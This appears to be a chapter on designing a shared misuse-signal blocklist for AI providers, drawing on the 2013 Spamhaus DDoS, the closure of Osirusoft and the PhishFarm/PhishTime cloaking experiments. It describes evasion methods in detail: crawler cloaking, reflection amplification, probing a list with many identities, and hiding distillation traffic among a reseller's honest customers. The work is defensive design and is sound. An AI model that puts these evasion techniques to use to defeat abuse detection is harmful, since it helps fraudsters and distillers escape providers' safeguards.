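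## Withstanding attacks and evasion

A few of the people on a shared list will attack the service itself, so that no member can rely on it. Many more will try to evade it, which makes individual entries less effective but leaves the service running.

### The 2013 flood against Spamhaus

In March 2013 a group of spammers and hosting companies tried to force Spamhaus offline. According to Krebs on Security (2016), investigators traced the attack to Spamhaus's listing of several IP address ranges belonging to Cyberbunker, a Dutch hosting company. They accused Sven Olaf Kamphuis, whose company provided services to Cyberbunker, of coordinating the attack. He denied taking part.

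The attackers used a denial-of-service attack, which sends so much traffic to a target that real users can't get through. They sent short requests to badly configured DNS servers and forged the return address, so the much longer answers went to Spamhaus. Prince (2013), in *The DDoS That Knocked Spamhaus Offline (And How We Mitigated It)*, estimates that this multiplied the attackers' traffic about a hundredfold.

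The flood took down Spamhaus's website and part of its email. Spamhaus then signed up with Prince's company, Cloudflare, which spread the traffic across 23 data centres so that none had to absorb all of it. The flood grew from about 10 to 120 gigabits per second within days. When that didn't work, the attackers targeted the companies that sold Cloudflare its bandwidth and internet exchanges in London, Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Hong Kong. According to Prince's *The DDoS that almost broke the Internet* (2013), one large carrier reported more than 300 gigabits per second. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Where Were You During the Great DDoS Cybergeddon of 2013?* (2013) gives a similar figure. Krebs on Security reports that the attack briefly knocked Cloudflare offline, but Prince describes only congestion.

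Spamhaus's blocklist mostly kept working during the DDoS attack because volunteer organisations ran copies of the DNS servers that mail servers query. Sources inside Spamhaus said its list data hadn't come under significant attack, according to Cisco's *Chronology of a DDoS* (2013).

Designers can probably learn more from two smaller parts of the attack than from the flood. The attackers appear to have hijacked a Spamhaus IP address and put their own server behind it. That server returned "listed" for every query, so mail servers that queried it rejected legitimate mail. In chat logs that Krebs on Security published, one participant called email Spamhaus's weakest point because Cloudflare couldn't protect it, and added that without email nobody could be removed from the list. Flooding an AI service's appeals mailbox would likewise leave innocent people stuck on its list.

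Infosecurity Magazine's *British Spamhaus DDoS Teen Walks Free* reports that a London teenager who pleaded guilty received 240 hours of community service. Kamphuis was still on trial in the Netherlands in August 2016.

### The lists that closed in 2003

Smaller operators had much less help. From 2001 Joe Jared ran Osirusoft, which combined several blocklists into one (*Status of relays.osirusoft.com*, 2025). In August 2003, after repeated flooding attacks, he closed it by listing every address on the internet. Herbert (2003), in *relays.osirusoft.com*, wrote that attackers had hit at least three blocklists that week. Scheidell (2003), in *Someone hacked anti-spam database. World bouncing email*, passed on a report that servers using Osirusoft, including the FTC's, began rejecting all their email. In *R.I.P. Osirusoft* (2003), the owner of one mail server describes having considerable trouble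 with deliveries before he learned the cause.

Jared explained on the website of his company, OsiruSoft, that he needed to protect his business, and added, "I have a life and a wife to go with it." He listed everyone to stop the queries still flooding his network. But in May 2008, nearly five years later, he was still asking people to stop using the list.

Other lists closed because their operators feared an attack. In September 2003, Compu.net shut its blocklist before any flood of traffic arrived, because it thought the risk to its main business was too great (Shore (2003), in *Another DNS blacklist is taken down*). Spammers had already forged the company's name on their messages, which led some administrators to block its mail. A service for sharing misuse signals among AI providers shouldn't depend on an operator that has another business an attack could damage.

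### Planning for silence and wrong answers

Members should decide in advance what their systems will do if the service stops responding or starts giving wrong answers. Many of Osirusoft's users had never decided this, so their mail software followed its default behavior.

If the service stops responding, a member can keep using its own copy of the phishing addresses until the entries expire. It should be stricter with entries about people, because it can no longer ask the operator whether an entry is still valid. A match should only prompt the member to check its own records, without even a temporary limit on the account. If the outage lasts a week, the member should stop using the list of people, since it may not be receiving news of successful appeals.

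Members need other protection against wrong answers. If the operator digitally signs every update, members can reject updates from an impostor, such as the one who hijacked Spamhaus's address. A signature doesn't help when the mistake is the operator's own, as when Google listed every website in 2009. To catch such mistakes, Levine's standard for DNS blocklists forbids listing the address 127.0.0.1, so servers can detect a broken list by checking for that address. A signal-sharing service for AI providers could reserve an invented email address for the same purpose. If an update makes the list much longer than usual, members could also hold it back until someone has phoned the operator.

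### Experiments with fake phishing sites

Most attackers try to evade detection rather than attack the service itself. On the web, they often use cloaking, which shows harmless content to inspectors and harmful content to victims.

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (*PhishFarm*) measured how well cloaking works by putting up 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal's login page in 2017 and 2018, with PayPal's permission. They reported the sites to ten organisations and watched for warnings in the main browsers. In the 2018 round, blocklists caught 49% of the uncloaked sites their crawlers had tried to visit but only 23% of the cloaked ones, and cloaking raised the average time to the first listing from 126 to 238 minutes.

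Google listed 97% of the uncloaked phishing sites that the researchers reported to it directly, but only 3% of the sites that showed the phishing page only to American desktop users. It missed most of the latter because its crawler almost always first visited from a predictable address outside the United States and stopped checking if it didn't find the phishing page.

The researchers also found that mobile Chrome and Safari showed no warnings in either round, and mobile Firefox showed none in the second, although the browsers' settings implied that protection was on. In a statement in Gizchina's *Google Safe Browsing API didnt display attack warning for over a year*, the researchers attributed the problem to a move to a new mobile system meant to save data. ZDNet (2019) reported that the gap lasted more than a year, which suggests that nobody was routinely checking whether warnings appeared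 on phones.

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020), in *PhishTime*, then launched 2,862 more test sites in six rounds over nine months. These are the results for Safe Browsing on desktop computers:

| Test site | Listed within a week | Median time to listing |
|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 93% | 57 minutes |
| Basic cloaking, reached through a second web address | 89% | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Hidden from known crawlers | 100% | 1 hour 37 minutes |
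| Hidden until the visitor moved the mouse, clicked a pop-up or solved a puzzle | 0% | Never |

Mobile protection had improved but was still patchy. Mobile Chrome and Safari blocked 58% of the sites that used no evasion and none of the sites built to appear only on phones.

Coverage of the sites without evasion would have been almost 100% but for one bad round in September 2019, when Safe Browsing's coverage fell to 65%. Oest and colleagues believe a key cause was a fault in PayPal's crawler, which had stopped visiting most of the sites reported to it. One contributor's fault had weakened protection in other companies' browsers, and PayPal fixed it only after the researchers pointed it out. The Anti-Phishing Working Group has since proposed permanent testing of this kind in *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*. A signal-sharing service for AI providers could do the same by having a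 test account misuse one member's model in an agreed way, then timing how long the signal takes to reach the other members.

Google listed far more cloaked sites when reports included evidence. It listed 20% of the 54 sites that the researchers reported by web address alone, and 91% of another 54 that they reported with a screenshot and the page's source code. However, the median time to listing rose from 38 minutes to ten hours. *PhishLang* (2024) found that reporting the sites Safe Browsing had missed raised its detection of one kind of evasion from 35% to 73%. AI providers need evidence in reports even more because they can't see each other's conversations.

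### More recent tests

Chrome also has a detector that examines pages on the user's device, so it should see what the victim sees. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this detector gets sites onto Google's list. By April 2023, 10% of the study's uncloaked sites were being added to the list within an hour and 51% within a week. The cloaked sites remained largely unblocked.

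In October 2026 researchers used an AI system to search newly registered websites and confirmed 4,042 live scams. *ReDence* (2026) reports that Safe Browsing flagged 16% of them when they were found and 33% a week later, even though the researchers had reported every site. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because most of the sites were other kinds of scams, such as fake shops and job offers. Safe Browsing initially flagged 44% of the sites that stole login details but only 8% of the rest. A service seems to be best at catching the misuse it was built for, so an AI service designed to catch distillation might well miss romance scams.

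Evasion tools have also become easy to buy. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 97% of 2,933 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building a fake site. But many attackers use the same code. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found that a large share of the kits it examined contained very similar or identical evasion packages. Those packages can become a signal. The same paper also found 284 kits with no evasion.

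### What short lifetimes do to a list

Google's finding that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes and the October 2026 test, in which 59% of the scam sites were still online after a week, can both be true. Suppose attackers launch 100 sites a day, of which 90 last ten minutes and ten last a week. At any moment, about 70 of the week-long sites are online but, on average, fewer than one of the ten-minute sites. A researcher who looks for live sites would therefore find almost only long-lived ones.

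Blocklists can do little about a site that lasts ten minutes. Safe Browsing's fastest listings in the PhishTime experiments took about 20 minutes, by which time such a site would already be offline. The list still makes attacks more work, because an attacker who wants to stay online all day now needs 144 ten-minute sites instead of one. That deters people with little time or money, but others can use software to create the sites.

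One way to counter evasion is to list whatever attackers keep using after an individual site is gone. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to catch the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 addresses that the researchers hadn't known about, and at least one security scanner later flagged 80% of them. AI providers could similarly share a fraud ring's behaviour pattern and servers along with its accounts.

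### The cost of a new identity

A new web domain costs perhaps ten dollars and works within minutes, and a page on a free host costs nothing. An AI account usually takes more: an email address, often a phone number, and a payment card for heavy use. Attackers can rent phone numbers briefly, so the card is usually the hardest to replace.

Suppose a set of these details costs $20, and a fraudster uses the same set at four providers, each of which bans him after ten days on average. Without sharing, he gets 40 days of account use, at 50 cents a day. With perfect sharing, the first ban ends all four accounts. If bans come at random, the first arrives after two and a half days on average, so he gets ten days of use across the four accounts, at $2 a day.

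In this example, sharing makes misuse four times as expensive, which is the most it can do with four providers. A spammer who earns a dollar a day from each account would have to stop. A distiller with 20,000 accounts would pay $40,000 a day instead of $10,000, and might still find that worthwhile. Someone who already buys separate details for each provider pays $2 a day with or without the shared list.

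AI providers do have one advantage over browser makers, who have no say in how people register domains. They set the terms for new accounts. A provider can keep usage limits low until an account has some history, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking out for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. Patient attackers can open accounts months before they need them. (The PhishTime researchers did this with their domains, registering them six months ahead so that their age wouldn't arouse suspicion.)

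### How attackers would adapt

Distillers already switch to another route when a provider blocks them, and resellers mix the distillers' requests with those of honest customers. Operators of a shared service should expect fraudsters to copy both methods. Sharing signals helps providers catch an attacker who switches only if the new account has something in common with the old one. Mixing is similar to cloaking, because an investigator who samples a reseller's traffic may see only ordinary requests.

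Even without access to the list, an attacker may also test whether an identity is on it by opening accounts under 100 names and seeing which ones a provider closes. Members must notify listed people, so he will already know that some of the names are listed, but members don't have to let him check names instantly.

Other offenders will switch to open-weight models, where no provider can cut them off because nobody can recall a copy that is already on somebody's computer. This matters most for ordinary fraud, because a scammer who needs friendly messages doesn't need the best model, and a ban may delay him by only an afternoon. Switching doesn't help distillers, who want the outputs of one particular model and can get them only from a service that runs it.

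Displacement also means that a successful ban may prevent less harm than it seems. The provider sees the misuse stop on its own model but can't see it resume elsewhere. The provider also loses the chance to watch what the offender does next, which is one reason to investigate a fraud ring before closing its accounts. Some traces remain visible, because a scammer still needs phishing pages or fake apps, which existing blocklists can catch. If he rents computers to run the model, the rental company can close his account.

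### Defences and their limits

| Defence | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored servers | Keep the list available during a flood | They copy errors too, and don't protect the appeals mailbox |
| Query limits | Slow down anyone testing many identities | Attackers can spread tests over many networks and providers |
| Delayed or varied responses | Make it harder to tell which detail caused a ban | Misuse continues during the delay |
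| Planted entries | Reveal which member leaked the list | They work only after a leak, and don't identify the employee |

**Mirrored servers** take little extra work in this design, because every member already has its own copy of the list. The weak point is the key holder, which computes the hashes of customers' details. If a flood of traffic takes it offline, no member can check new customers. A second site would help, but it would also give thieves a second place to steal the key. The members could instead split the key among three bodies, so that any two can compute the hashes together but none can do so alone.

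Query limits at the key holder stop a member's employee from checking every phone number, but they don't stop an outsider from testing identities through a member's sign-up page. Each member also needs to limit how many accounts it opens per day for one card or network, with a higher limit for universities and other shared networks.

A provider can delay its response when a few more days of misuse would do little harm. It might wait a random one to five days after confirming spam before it closes the account, but it shouldn't wait if someone is writing ransomware. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the stolen data is less useful. They report that distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer has no such check and would get worse answers, so a provider should never alter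 answers because of a match alone.

**Planted entries** can trace a leak to a member if each member receives slightly different ones. With 12 members, the operator could include four invented phishing addresses, each in one of two versions. The 16 possible combinations are enough to give every member its own. The operator owns the addresses and publishes them nowhere else, so a visit from a stranger suggests that somebody has shared the list. If the visitor tries all four, the versions show whose copy it was. Two members who compare their copies could spot the differences and remove them.

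### Who would still get caught

A shared service would still catch people who reuse their own phone number or card because they don't expect the second provider to know about the first. It would also catch many larger operations, since replacing everything at once is tedious. Even among 183 real phishing sites that had escaped prompt blocklisting, Oest and colleagues found at least 42 that shared a domain or part of their web address with another phishing site.

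Distillers are harder to stop for long, but providers can keep finding them if they share patterns of behavior that distillers can't avoid. The service would mostly miss a careful fraudster who uses new details for every account and sends few requests. It would also miss a reseller's hidden customers unless the reseller helps identify them, and it would have nothing to match when someone runs an open-weight model at home.
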